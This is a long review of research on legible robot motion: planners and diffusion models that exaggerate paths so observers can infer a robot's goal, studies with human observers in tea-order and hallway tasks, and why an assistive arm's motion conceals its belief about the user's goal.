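A robot that can score a path's legibility can also search for a path with a higher score. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) do this with functional gradient ascent. The planner starts with the most predictable path, in the simplest case a straight line, represented as a series of points. It calculates which direction each point should move to raise the legibility score, shifts the points slightly in those directions while keeping the path smooth, and repeats.

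When a robot reaches for the right-hand object of two, its path gradually bulges out to the right. Animators call this exaggeration, one of twelve principles developed at Disney. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, points out that nobody had programmed the robot to exaggerate. The bulge results from the score, because points further to the right are further out of the way for a robot going to the left-hand object.

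The path bends more when the two objects are close together, or when they are close to the robot and there is less room to show a difference. Changing the weight f(t) moves the bulge earlier or later. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's examples, the planner moved the path much nearer to an obstacle than an observer would expect, in order to distinguish the two goals. The search can also stop at a path that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so the result may depend on where the search starts.

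### Why too much exaggeration confuses

In some scenes, the search can keep finding higher-scoring paths indefinitely. Dragan and Srinivasa proved this for two goals and a cost based on squared velocity. At every point on the path, moving further from the wrong goal still raises the score, so the path can become arbitrarily strange.

The table above shows the same tendency. A gripper that travels out to (3, 1) before turning back to the tissue follows a path 64 per cent longer than the straight one. At (3, 1) the modelled observer still gives the tissue a probability of 0.999, because the path is a much worse way to reach the cup. A real person would see a gripper well to the right of both objects, and might reasonably conclude that it was heading for neither or that the robot was broken. The model doesn't allow for either possibility, because its probabilities for the tissue and the cup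 always add up to one.

Dragan and Srinivasa's remedy is a limit on cost, which they call a trust region. The planner may raise the legibility score only among paths that satisfy

C[ξ] ≤ L

where L is the highest cost at which the designer still trusts the model of the observer. When the next adjustment would exceed L, the planner removes the part of it that adds cost and keeps the rest. In the example, a limit 10 per cent above the cost of the straight path would allow the path through (1, 1) and exclude the one through (3, 1).

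In 2013, Dragan and Srinivasa tested seven trust region sizes, from zero, which allows only the predictable path, to 320 in the units of their cost function. They recruited 320 people online and got usable answers from 297. Each person watched one video, slowed to 28 seconds, of a dot heading for one of two goals, and stopped the video when they felt sure which goal it was.

Region size significantly affected scores (p < 0.001) and explained about 20 per cent of their variation, far more than path type had in the earlier experiment. Every region of 20 or more produced a more legible path than the straight line, and the average score was highest at 40. Scores then levelled off, although the researchers had expected them to fall beyond some point.

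The average did not show a split among viewers of the most exaggerated path. Most either stopped the video near the beginning, when the dot first veered to one side, or waited until the end. Because viewers chose when to answer and hardly any answered in the middle, the measure could not show whether the middle of the path confused them.

In a follow-up with 90 people, the researchers showed only the first half of the path and asked viewers to predict the goal, rate their confidence and rate how strongly they believed the dot was going to neither goal. Confidence and accuracy were higher with a region of 40 than with zero or 320. The overall effect on confidence was significant (p = 0.03). The researchers report a p-value of 0.45 for a follow-up comparison, but this does not fit its t statistic of 2.43 and is probably a misprint. The result for the neither-goal rating was much stronger, with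 significantly higher ratings from viewers of the most exaggerated path than from viewers of the moderate one (p < 0.001).

Moderate exaggeration thus helped people, but a large amount made some of them doubt that they understood the scene. The trust region keeps the robot away from paths on which the model fails, but Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge that it does not correct the model. The best limit on exaggeration for a dot on a screen is weak evidence about the best limit for an arm over a real table. They propose learning the limit from the user or setting it by how ambiguous the scene is.

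### Learning legible motion from examples

The original planner needs a cost function and, for each goal, the minimum cost of reaching it from any point. A simple formula gives this minimum for a dot on an empty screen, but it is hard to compute for a seven-joint arm among obstacles. More recent methods avoid the calculation by learning from recorded movements.

*Legibility Diffuser* (Bronars, Cheng and Xu, 2024) generates robot movements with a diffusion model, a kind of neural network also used to generate images. During training, the network learns to predict the random noise added to recorded movements. To produce a new movement, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise it predicts, step by step, until a sequence of robot actions remains.

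Ordinarily, the network predicts the noise for one goal. Legibility Diffuser makes three predictions at each step, one for the intended goal, one for the other goal and one for no goal in particular, and combines them:

noise = (1 + w) · intended − α · w · other − (1 − α) · w · no goal

The guidance weight w sets how strongly the movement should differ from the alternatives, and α sets how much of that guidance steers away from the other goal. With w at zero, the method is an ordinary diffusion policy. The best results came with α close to 1, where nearly all the guidance steered away from the other goal. The weight w also has to shrink as the movement goes on, because a strong weight throughout took the robot into positions its training data did not cover, and it often failed to recover.

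The system learned to reach for one of two blocks from 200 demonstrations that people gave by remote control in simulation. Bronars and colleagues scored its movements on a scale where 0 is the least legible demonstration and 1 is the most legible. It averaged 1.14 in simulation, compared with 0.77 for the ordinary diffusion policy and 0.45 for the demonstrations. On a real arm, it averaged 0.68, compared with 0.42 for the ordinary policy. It reached its target as often as the ordinary policy did.

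A network can only imitate what its demonstrations contain. In a simulated kitchen, the robot had to show its goal by handling a revealing object early. In the hardest version, Legibility Diffuser scored only slightly better than the ordinary policy (0.26 against 0.22) because few demonstrations went straight to that object. The kitchen task also shows that legibility can depend on the order of actions as well as the shape of a path. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) addresses such cases, in which a robot chooses the steps of a task so that an observer can recognise its goal.

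The legibility score for the blocks was a rule of thumb that adds up the robot's distance from the wrong block over the movement, with early moments counting for more. No observers watched the robot and guessed its goal. In the tissue and cup example, this rule would give a higher score to (3, 1), which is 5 units from the cup, than to (1, 1), which is 3.61 units away, although people in the 2013 follow-up lost confidence when a path swung too far out. It would even give a higher score to a gripper still at the start, 4.12 units from the cup, than to one that had made the helpful move to (1, 1). A higher score may well mean that people would understand the robot sooner, but it can also mean that the robot has passed the point where exaggeration helps.

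Legibility Diffuser is designed to find the most legible movement it can. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) made the degree of legibility adjustable. Their system, Legibility Modulator, takes a number between −1 and 1. The robot moves as legibly as it can at 1, follows what they treat as the predictable path at 0, and moves as ambiguously as possible at −1, which a robot with an opponent might want.

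To train the system, the researchers generated many different curved paths to each target and ranked them by legibility. Their score uses the probability of the intended goal at each point, which they calculate from how close the point is to each goal, ignoring where the path started. One network then learns to draw a path with a requested rank, and a second turns the path into robot actions. At the most legible setting, the system roughly matched Legibility Diffuser in simulated reaching. The score fell smoothly as the researchers lowered the setting, but they did not test whether a viewer can tell a setting of 0.5 from 1.

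*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that moves legibly only when it treats the scene as ambiguous, and otherwise takes the efficient path. If the cup is at the far end of the table, for example, the robot has no reason to swing wide on its way to the tissue. The system draws an ellipse around the region between the robot and its target, and treats the scene as ambiguous if another object lies inside it. Two small networks steer a larger network that stays unchanged. One was trained on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and the other on the most efficient fifth.

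In 100 simulated runs, Jacquet Crétides and colleagues compared their system with their own reconstruction of Legibility Diffuser. When the blocks were close together, Legibility Diffuser kept further from the wrong block, with a normalised score of 0.89 against 0.70, but its paths were much less efficient, at 0.13 against 0.43. When the blocks were far apart, their system scored 0.80 for efficiency and Legibility Diffuser scored 0.31. They also ran their system on a real arm. The system took about five seconds to generate a movement, which suits a robot that plans a whole reach in advance better than one whose user changes her command many times a second.

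The three diffusion systems make legible motion easier to produce and adjust. But all three teams measured legibility by formula and left studies with human observers for later, so the strongest evidence that people infer goals better from such paths still comes from work on older planners and later tests in joint tasks.

### What the model assumes about the observer

The model assumes that the observer and the robot consider the same candidate goals. Suppose there is also a spoon at (3, 4), to the right of the tissue, and the robot has left it out of its calculations. When the gripper makes its exaggerated move to (1, 1), an observer who considers all three objects gives the tissue a probability of only 0.20 and the spoon 0.79. After the straight move to (0.25, 1), the tissue would still have led with 0.49. The exaggeration meant to make the goal clear would therefore mislead her. Dragan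 and Srinivasa found that when the true goal is the middle one of three, the most legible path can be the same as the predictable one, because a bend in either direction suggests one of the neighbours.

The observer must also expect the robot to minimize the same quantity that the planner assumes. The five people each imagined a different reach for HERB, which suggests that observers' expectations often don't match the planner's. Even observers who all expect short paths may differ in how strictly they expect them. Suppose an observer multiplies path length by 1 instead of 5 because she thinks the robot is clumsy. The move to (1, 1) then raises her probability for the tissue only to 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the observer in the example.

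Dragan explored two ways to align the expectations of robot and observer. The robot can learn a cost function from the observer's demonstrations, or the observer can become familiar with the robot by watching it. Early results suggested that familiarity helps much more when the robot moves fairly naturally.

The observer also has to see the path and pay attention to it. The legibility score gives the most weight to the start of a movement, so someone who looks up late misses the part designed to be clearest. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) plans motion for several observers who may have limited views, rather than assuming a single observer who sees everything. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) examines legible motion in a hallway when people are distracted.

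Finally, the robot must know its own goal, because the legibility score contains G*. An assistive arm has no goal of its own. Its designer could replace G* with the inferred goal, and the arm would then bend its path away from the cup. But the arm would make the same move to (1, 1) whether it was 90 or 55 per cent confident that the user wanted the tissue, and the observer in the example would assign the tissue a probability of 0.95 in both cases.

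## Whether legible motion helps the people who watch it

In most of the experiments so far, viewers watched a robot and named its goal. Someone who works beside a robot has to act on her guess, often while busy with something else, and a clearer path helps her only if it improves what she does next. In the studies that follow, the robot has its own goal and does not have to infer it.

### Filling tea orders with a robot

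In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues asked 18 people to fill tea orders together with a two-armed robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup while the person gathered ingredients from bins of the matching colour, so the person could not start until they knew which cup the robot was reaching for.

Each person worked with three types of motion. Predictable motion took the efficient path to the cup, and legible motion exaggerated that path to show that the robot was reaching for that cup and not its neighbour. Functional motion only had to reach the cup without hitting anything. Its planner tried random arm positions until they connected the start to the goal, which can produce strange detours. All the reaches took the same amount of time.

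The important trial was the third order in each round, when the two remaining cups stood close together. The researchers timed how long people took to name the right cup or reach for the right ingredients. This coordination time was 33 per cent shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = 0.01), and 17 of the 18 people were faster. People took much longer with functional motion than with either of the others. In the first order, where the cups stood far apart, legible motion had no advantage over predictable motion because the direct path already made the goal clear.

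The faster guesses did not reliably make the whole task faster. Fifteen people finished the third order sooner with legible motion, but the average difference was not significant (p = 0.27). Video recordings suggest that some people lost part of their head start because they were unsure of their guess. They identified the right cup early, then hesitated while collecting the ingredients and looked back at the robot to check.

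The participants' opinions also depended on how the researchers asked. When people had to say which robot "program" was fastest, easiest and best, legible motion scored significantly higher than predictable motion (p < 0.01), and 12 of the 18 preferred it. But when they rated each program separately for qualities such as fluency, trust and comfort, the differences between legible and predictable motion were not significant. The separate ratings may have had little room to show a difference. For example, people already rated predictable motion 6 out of 7 on average for how easy it was to tell what the robot was reaching for, and legible motion 6.61.

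The poor results for functional motion don't show how confusing a functional planner usually is, because for each reach the researchers generated several functional paths and used the one with the lowest legibility score. Some participants thought the robot took detours to search for a cup or to trick them, and one of them liked the functional program best.

Participants also rated legible motion at least as predictable as predictable motion. Some called the exaggerated path direct or efficient, and some thought the straight path had first headed for the wrong cup. Dragan and colleagues suspected that people were rationalizing, believing they had expected whatever motion helped them coordinate. In an online follow-up, 16 people compared videos of the two motions without having to infer a goal, and they picked the predictable one as closer to their expectations about 70 per cent of the time.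 This suggests that exaggeration may bother people less when they need the information it gives them. It also means that a questionnaire after a joint task is a poor way to tell whether the motion was predictable.

### Straight paths, curved paths and the robot's hand

Exaggeration may work less well when there are many objects. In *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths* (around 2014), Zhao, Shome and colleagues sat 30 people in front of a Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot, which reached for one of ten cups in a crowded row. Each person watched 150 eight-second reaches and turned a pointer towards the cup they thought the robot was reaching for. The researchers recorded when the pointer settled on the right cup.

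The study compared five kinds of reach, which differed in the arm's path and the hand's direction. People settled on the right cup soonest when the hand travelled in a straight line and pointed at the cup all the way. An exaggerated curve with a pointing hand came second. The shortest path in joint angles was the most confusing early in the reach. People got faster with practice, mostly between the first 50 reaches and the next 50.

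This experiment found no significant difference between straight and curved paths in any of nine sets of comparisons, which covered three levels of accuracy in each of three blocks of trials. Later work nevertheless cites it as evidence that straight paths express intent better. The evidence about the hand is stronger. When the arm followed a straight line, people found the exact cup significantly sooner with a pointing hand than with a hand that faced down, in all three blocks.

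Zhao and colleagues suggest that the curve lost its advantage because the cups were crowded together. This fits the earlier example of the tissue, cup and spoon, in which bending away from the cup made the robot seem to head for the spoon. A robot reaching for an object in the middle of a row cannot swing away from the neighbours on both sides at once, though it can still point its hand at the object.

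The robot's form matters too. In *Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion*, Bodden, Rakita and colleagues (2016) experimentally compared several methods of generating motion and found that each method's merits depended on the arm's design and the measure of success. Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018), in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, summarize that work as showing that simple and straight motions can be as expressive as curved ones, depending on how humanlike the robot is.

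Kebüde and colleagues also asked whether people exaggerate when they want to be understood. Fourteen participants reached for one of two bottles that stood 5 cm apart. The experimenter ignored them in one condition and watched them in the other, where they tried to make their choice clear through the reach alone, without pointing or looking at the bottle. When they tried to be clear, they took about 750 milliseconds instead of 650, opened their hand fully earlier in the reach, and often changed their grip. They rarely swung their arm noticeably wide.

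The researchers then built these cues into videos of a simulated arm. Thirty people each watched 96 videos and stopped each one when they felt sure of the target. Their score on each video was the fraction that had played when they stopped it, or 1 if they answered wrongly, so a lower score was better.

| Cues in the robot's reach | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.53 |
| Exaggerated path only | 0.63 |
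| Exaggerated path and changed grip | 0.49 |
| Slower reach and changed grip | 0.46 |
| All four cues | 0.44 |

Exaggeration alone made people's guesses worse, although the best combination included it. Kebüde and colleagues suggest this was because viewers could not judge depth well on a flat screen and the robot exaggerated only sideways. They also based the exaggerated path on one participant's reach rather than on a planner that maximizes legibility, so the result does not show that a planned curve would fail too. The benefit of slowing down is also uncertain because the score measures time as a fraction of the video's length. A slower reach therefore gets a better score even if viewers need just as many seconds to answer.

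### Where the observer sits

The original legibility score assumes that the observer knows exactly where the gripper is. A real observer sees it from one side, and may barely see a movement that would be obvious from above. In the earlier example, the gripper's move to (1, 1) raised the probability of the tissue to 0.95. Suppose the observer sits to the right of the table with her eyes close to its surface. The gripper's sideways move now brings it towards her, which is hard to see, and the tissue hides the cup, so she learns almost nothing from the same move about which object the robot is reaching for.

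In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (2016), Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa changed the planner to account for the observer's viewpoint. Their planner projects the robot's path and the goals onto the flat picture the observer sees, then maximizes legibility there. From the side, the more distant of two bottles appears higher in the picture, so a robot reaching for it exaggerates its motion upwards instead of sideways.

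In an online test with a simulated robot arm and 278 usable responses, viewers saw parts of the reach from one of two angles and guessed the goal. They were right 44 per cent of the time when the path was planned for their viewpoint, and 20 per cent when it was planned for an observer who sees everything. This is a large improvement, but if viewers only had two bottles to choose between, as in the paper's main example, random guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time. Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that from some angles the arm's motion may not be enough to show the goal, and suggest moving the robot's head and torso as well.

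In a similar test with a dot, which drew 196 responses, the path planned for the viewpoint also scored higher (p = 0.04), but it caused a new misunderstanding. The dot rose to indicate the farther goal and then had to come down to reach it, so several viewers thought it had changed its mind.

Objects can also hide part of a path. Nikolaidis and colleagues showed people a dot that passed behind a screen with a small window. The usual planner made the dot swing wide and miss the window. The new planner sent it past the window, where a glimpse would help the observer most. This path scored higher in a test with 94 responses (p = 0.01). The advantage was largest while the dot was behind the screen and almost disappeared once it came out.

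A mobile robot poses a further problem, because the person it is meant to inform may be looking elsewhere. *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation* (Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni, 2022) describes a planner for robots such as restaurant waiters that tries to place the part of the route that reveals the robot's goal within a particular observer's field of view. Keeping the motion in view is probably easier with an arm fixed to a wheelchair, since the user always sees it from roughly the same place.

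### How well the formulas match people's guesses

Researchers usually test a new legibility planner by comparing its best path with one alternative. That shows little about how well the formula behind the planner scores other paths, and comparing every pair of ten formulas would take 45 experiments. In *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) instead collected people's guesses about a fixed set of paths and checked how well ten formulas from six papers predicted those guesses.

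The researchers designed eight paths by hand for a real robot arm reaching for one of three objects. They showed videos of the paths to 640 people online, about 80 per path. Each person saw the first quarter of a path, then half, then three quarters, then all of it, and guessed the goal after each clip. The researchers measured the legibility of each of the 32 clips by the share of correct guesses.

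The formulas matched these results only moderately. Most correlations were around 0.5 in size, where 1 would mean that a formula ranked the clips exactly as people's guesses did. One formula did much better, but it uses people's guesses as an input, so it takes as much work as asking people directly. The best of the others compares the gripper's direction of motion with the direction of the goal. Wallkotter and colleagues did not tune any of the formulas to the scene, and tuning might have improved them.

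Even a correlation of 0.5 may overstate how well some formulas measure legibility. People generally guessed better when they had seen more of the path, so a formula whose score rises as the arm moves forward would correlate with their accuracy to some extent, even if it could not tell a clear path from a confusing one. By contrast, the formulas designed for reinforcement learning penalize long paths, and their scores fell as people's guesses improved.

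In a second experiment, 102 people watched the first half of two simulated reaches, each from one of three angles. The angle changed how often they guessed correctly, but most of the formulas gave a path the same score from every angle. By Dragan and Srinivasa's score, the straight path was more legible, but people found the other one clearer. Two paths are too few to rank the formulas, but the experiment is another reason to be careful with the recent diffusion systems, whose designers measured legibility only by formula.

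### Passing a robot in a hallway

A person who meets a robot in a hallway has to respond to its movement while she is moving herself. Unlike the person filling tea orders, she needs to know on which side the robot will pass, and where it will end up matters little to her.

In September 2026, *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* reported two studies of such encounters. The researchers used room dividers to build a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long. In the first study, 45 people from a university walked up and down it to put stickers on a pad at each end, while a wheeled robot travelled in the opposite direction at 0.33 metres per second. Each person completed five trials of about 80 seconds, one with each of these strategies:

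- With goal-based legibility, the robot made clear which end of the hallway it was going to.
- With fixed-side legibility, it made clear on which side it would pass. The software picked the side at random beforehand and did not change it during the encounter.
- With adaptive-side legibility, it signalled the side that the person seemed less likely to take, and switched if her movement changed.
- With Social Momentum, an older method, it reinforced whichever passing side was emerging from the way the two were moving.
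- With no legibility, it only avoided collisions and made progress towards its end of the hallway.

After each trial, participants rated the robot's competence and their own discomfort on nine-point scales. The researchers counted an encounter as resolved once the person and the robot had settled on courses that would keep their centres at least 0.8 metres apart, and used the recorded movements to calculate how long before passing this happened. They also estimated how much of the avoidance the robot had done.

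| Strategy | Competence | Discomfort | Seconds between resolving the encounter and passing | Robot's share of the avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 | 23% |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 | 19% |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 | 18% |
| No legibility | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 | 14% |
| Goal-based | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 | 9% |

People rated Social Momentum and the adaptive-side strategy as significantly more competent than the other three. People also walked more smoothly, with less acceleration, with the three strategies that signalled a side than with goal-based or no legibility. The adaptive-side strategy caused significantly less discomfort than the fixed-side and goal-based strategies, but no other difference in discomfort was significant.

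Goal-based legibility failed here because the robot always went to the opposite end of the hallway, so participants knew its destination before it moved. The efficient path, straight ahead, was also the most legible by this definition, but it didn't show them where to walk. Some complained that the robot ignored them or took the path they were already on.

It is less clear that the other strategies worked because people understood the robot better. When participants rated whether they could quickly and accurately tell where the robot wanted to go, the five strategies did not differ significantly. This may be partly because the wording could be taken to refer to the end of the hallway. But an encounter is also resolved earlier if the robot gets out of the way. The robot's share of the avoidance never exceeded 23 per cent, but it was larger with the three strategies that signalled a side than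 with the other two. The researchers acknowledge that their adaptive strategies combine clear signals with accommodating behaviour.

The fixed-side strategy helps separate the two, because it signalled a side without accommodating the person's choice. People passed on the same side in 69 per cent of all encounters, but the fixed-side robot went against this habit about half the time. Encounters with it were still resolved about a second earlier than those with no legibility. But people rated it no more competent, and some found it aimless or said it didn't adapt to them. An early signal seems to help people coordinate even when the robot's choice doesn't suit them, but they think better of a robot that also adapts.

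### Distracted observers

A distracted person may miss the robot's signal. The hallway researchers represent this with a parameter λ, which divides the cost of each path in their model of the observer. As λ rises, the observer comes closer to treating all of the robot's possible intentions as equally likely.

This is the inverse of the factor of 5 in the tissue and cup example. When λ rises from 0.2 to 1 there, the exaggerated move raises the probability of the tissue by only 0.11 over the straight move, instead of 0.26. The researchers still expected legible motion to help distracted people more than attentive ones, because distracted people would have more trouble avoiding the robot and might benefit from even a subtle signal.

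In their second study, 45 new participants did the same sticker task while they listened to a recorded passage through earbuds and answered questions about it on a phone. The robot used three of the strategies: Social Momentum, adaptive-side legibility and no legibility. The distraction had an effect, as these participants reported about twice the mental demand of the first group and walked more slowly, at 0.96 metres per second instead of 1.11.

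Legible motion still helped distracted people coordinate. Encounters were resolved 2.35 seconds before passing with Social Momentum, 1.78 seconds with the adaptive-side strategy and 0.81 seconds with no legibility, and all differences were significant. Social Momentum's lead over no legibility was 1.54 seconds, compared with 1.35 seconds in the first study. People also walked significantly more smoothly with Social Momentum than with no legibility, with the adaptive-side strategy in between. But their ratings of the three strategies no longer differed significantly, so questionnaires alone would not have shown the benefit.

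The researchers found no evidence that distraction made legible motion more or less useful. But they compared two separate groups of 45, so they could easily have missed a modest difference. The distraction was also fairly mild. More than 90 per cent of participants answered all the questions about the passage correctly, and the robot moved at about a third of their walking speed, so they could look down at the phone and still have time to react.

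## Why motion does not reveal the robot's belief

The user of an assistive arm is trying to infer the robot's belief from its movement, whereas the people who filled tea orders with a robot or passed one in a hallway only had to work out what it was about to do. The arm's software turns its belief into a command, then combines that command with the user's before the arm moves. At either step, different beliefs can lead to the same movement.

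### Averaging over the goals

Hindsight optimization picks the action with the lowest average cost, which Mullen and colleagues measured in squared distance to the goals. Call the gripper's next position x′, and call the average position of the goals, weighted by the belief, c. The average cost then splits into two parts:

Σ b(g) · ‖x′ − g‖² = ‖x′ − c‖² + Σ b(g) · ‖g − c‖²

The first part is the squared distance from the gripper to c, so the robot lowers the cost by heading for c. The second part measures how widely the belief is spread over the goals. No action can change it, so it has no effect on the movement. The arm's direction therefore depends on where the average lies, but not on how uncertain the robot is. The formula used by Hoegerman and colleagues also leads to c, because their assistive action is the weighted average of the straight lines from the gripper to each goal.

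Suppose a pen lies at (0, 4), halfway between the cup at (−1, 4) and the tissue at (1, 4), and the gripper is at (0, 0).

| Probability of cup | Probability of pen | Probability of tissue | Arm heads for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | (0, 4) |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | (0, 4) |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | (0, 4) |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | (0.4, 4) |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | (0.4, 4) |

A robot moves straight ahead whether it is certain the goal is the pen, has ruled out the pen and gives the cup and the tissue equal probability, or has no information at all. The direction may not show the inferred goal either, since a robot whose arm is heading for (0.4, 4) could have inferred either the tissue or the pen. Watching for longer doesn't help while the belief stays the same, because the average point doesn't move, so a robot that had ruled out the pen and was split evenly between the cup and the tissue would still move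 its arm all the way to the pen and stop there.

In one task in Mullen and colleagues' study, a robot arm had to put a strawberry on a plate with an obstacle in the way. Its four candidate goals were to go left of the obstacle, right of it, above it or straight through it, and it started by moving directly towards the obstacle. Under the averaging rule, the leftward and rightward motions cancel out when those two goals are equally probable, so the arm moves towards the obstacle just as it would if it had inferred that it should go straight through. The user may think the software has not detected the obstacle, when it has only failed to infer which side to take.

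Such cases are common because a belief often has more free numbers than the robot's motion. A belief over n goals has n − 1, because the probabilities must add up to one, while the velocity of the robot's hand has only three. In the shelf task of Mullen and colleagues, which had eight candidates, the belief had seven. A user who also watches how the hand turns gets three more numbers, for a total of six. The layout of the objects can reduce this further. The cup, the pen and the tissue lie in a row, so their weighted average can only move along that row, and the arm's direction gives the user one number about a belief that has two.

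With only the cup and the tissue as candidates, a single probability describes the robot's belief, so averaging loses no information in principle. A user who knew the rule could calculate that probability from the arm's direction. With a probability of 90 per cent for the tissue, the arm would move 11 degrees to the right of straight ahead, and with 55 per cent it would move 1 degree to the right. In practice, she would have to judge that difference by eye while also steering the arm.

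### Acting on the leading goal

A robot that helps only with its inferred goal discards almost everything else in its belief. Brooks and Szafir's robot begins to help when a goal's probability passes 50 per cent, and its share of control is fixed, so it moves the same way at 51 per cent confidence as at 99. Its movement can show at most that some goal has passed the threshold and, once the paths to the goals diverge, which one.

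Other systems increase the robot's share of control as its confidence rises, so its movement conveys some of this information. But in Gopinath and Argall's system, the share stopped rising at 70 per cent confidence when there were two goals, so 70 and 99 per cent produced the same help. In Liu and colleagues' system, the share depends on both the robot's confidence and its distance from the inferred goal. It is 40 per cent when confidence is 60 per cent or lower, and reaches 80 per cent only when the robot is both certain and close. In their simulation, a robot that was 80 per cent confident and 100 pixels from the goal would have 60 per cent of the control, and so would a completely certain robot 450 pixels away. The user would have to account for the distance to judge the robot's confidence.

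If the user lets go of the joystick, Liu and colleagues' robot takes over and moves at full speed towards the inferred goal, however confident it is. By letting go, she can learn which goal the robot has inferred, but not whether it gives that goal a probability of 51 or 99 per cent.

Liu and colleagues also measured how well people can name the inferred goal when the robot takes the efficient path. Twenty participants used a games controller to steer a dot towards one of two objects on a screen. In five trials per person, the robot gave ordinary assistance, and the software paused halfway so that participants could name the object they thought the robot had inferred. They were right in 54 of the 100 trials, when guessing would have been right in about 50. The objects were only about 2 degrees apart as seen from the starting point. The result shows how little a movement can convey in a hard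 layout, and people would presumably do better with objects further apart.

### Separating the robot's command from the user's

So far the user has been reading the assistive action, but what she sees is the combined motion. If she knows the robot's share of control α, she can in principle recover the assistive action by rearranging the formula for the weighted average:

assistive action = (motion − (1 − α) · user's command) / α

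Mullen and colleagues set α to 0.4, which gives

assistive action = 2.5 · motion − 1.5 · user's command

Any error in how she sees the motion is therefore multiplied by 2.5, and any error in how she remembers her own command by 1.5. In general, the factors are 1/α and (1 − α)/α, so both grow as the robot's share shrinks.

| Robot's share α | Factor for errors in the observed motion | Factor for errors in the remembered command |
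|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.01 |

Suppose the user pushes straight ahead and the robot, with a share of 0.4, pushes towards the tissue, 14 degrees to the right. The arm moves 5.6 degrees to the right. If she sees the arm's direction as 3 degrees too far left and remembers her own push as 5 degrees too far right, she does the subtraction and gets a robot command about 1 degree to the left of straight ahead. The robot then seems to be helping her reach the pen, when it is helping her reach the tissue.

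Nobody does this calculation while using a joystick, but a user who tries to judge what the robot is contributing still has to discount her own input somehow, and small misjudgements will be magnified in the same way. The problem disappears if she lets go, because her command is then zero and the arm moves in the direction of the assistive action. She can then learn the robot's command, but she gives up her own influence on the arm.

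If the share of control, α, changes, it becomes a second unknown. The same slight turn can then come from a strong push towards something nearly straight ahead or a weak push towards something far to the side. In the example, a robot with a 40 per cent share turns the arm by 5.6 degrees when it pushes towards the tissue. A robot with a 16 per cent share turns it by the same amount when it pushes towards a spoon at (3, 4), and the arm's speed differs by only 2 per cent between the two cases.

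α can also change for reasons other than the robot's confidence. Hoegerman and colleagues raise the robot's share by a fixed step for every moment the joystick is still, up to a maximum, and lower it when the user gives input. After she lets go, the arm may speed up simply because she has been waiting, and she could easily mistake this for growing confidence.

### Detours

The examples so far assume that the robot's command points at the object it is helping with, or at an average of several. A real arm often cannot move straight toward its target. Brooks and Szafir describe an arm that has to move away from the user's goal briefly to get past a joint limit, the point beyond which a joint will not turn. They suggest that a user who sees this may doubt whether the robot has inferred her goal correctly. Their robot approached each object through two or three positions that an expert had demonstrated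 as a safe way to grasp it, so it did not always aim at the object.

Suppose the arm is reaching for the tissue, but a row of bottles stands across the table, and the arm has to pass the row's left end at (−1, 1) to reach either the tissue or the cup. Under Dragan and Srinivasa's formula for inferring a goal from motion, a user who overlooks the bottles and expects the shortest path would give the cup a probability of 0.95 when the gripper reaches (−1, 1). If she takes the bottles into account, she would give the cup and the tissue 0.5 each, because the arm needs the detour to reach either one.

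People make this allowance when they can see the obstacle, as the viewers of Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's maze animations did. A user can also see a row of bottles, but not the joint limits of a seven-jointed arm or the distance the planner is set to keep from each object.

### What the user assumes about the robot

A user who sees the arm's motion perfectly still needs to know how the robot chooses its actions. Suppose the arm heads straight for the tissue at (1, 4). If the robot acts on the goal it considers most likely, it has inferred that the user wants the tissue. If it averages over the possible goals, it may have ruled out the tissue and given 50 per cent each to the cup at (−1, 4) and the spoon at (3, 4), because the average of those two positions is (1, 4). A user who assumes the wrong rule will draw the wrong conclusion with no sign of the mistake.

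She may also be wrong about what the robot is trying to minimize. The robot's designer may have set the arm to keep well clear of the cup when it is full, which makes the arm bear right on its way to the tissue. If she expects the shortest path, she will read that movement as a sign that the robot has inferred she wants the spoon.

Her list of candidate goals may also differ from the robot's. Suppose she wants the spoon, but the robot's list contains only the cup and the tissue. She pushes towards the spoon, 37 degrees to the right, and the robot pushes towards the tissue. With a robot share of 0.4, the arm moves 28 degrees to the right, which is between the two objects and closer to her direction. If she assumes that the spoon is on the robot's list, she may well think the robot is becoming more confident that she wants it. But the robot will never assign the spoon any probability, however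 much she pushes.

### What is known about reading minds from behaviour

Psychologists have found that to work out someone's beliefs from their movement, an observer usually has to infer a belief and a desire together. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) showed 16 participants animations of a student looking for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks come to his campus, but only two can park there at a time. In one animation he sees the Korean truck, walks past it to look behind a building, finds the Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. Participants judged that he wanted Mexican food most and had wrongly thought that the Mexican truck was probably behind the building.

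Only a belief and a desire together would explain that route. A student who liked Mexican food best but was sure the truck was absent would not have gone to look. When the student instead went straight to the Korean truck, his movement revealed much less about what he thought was behind the building or how he would rank the other two trucks. Similarly, an assistive arm on an efficient path to the tissue does nothing that would distinguish one belief from another.

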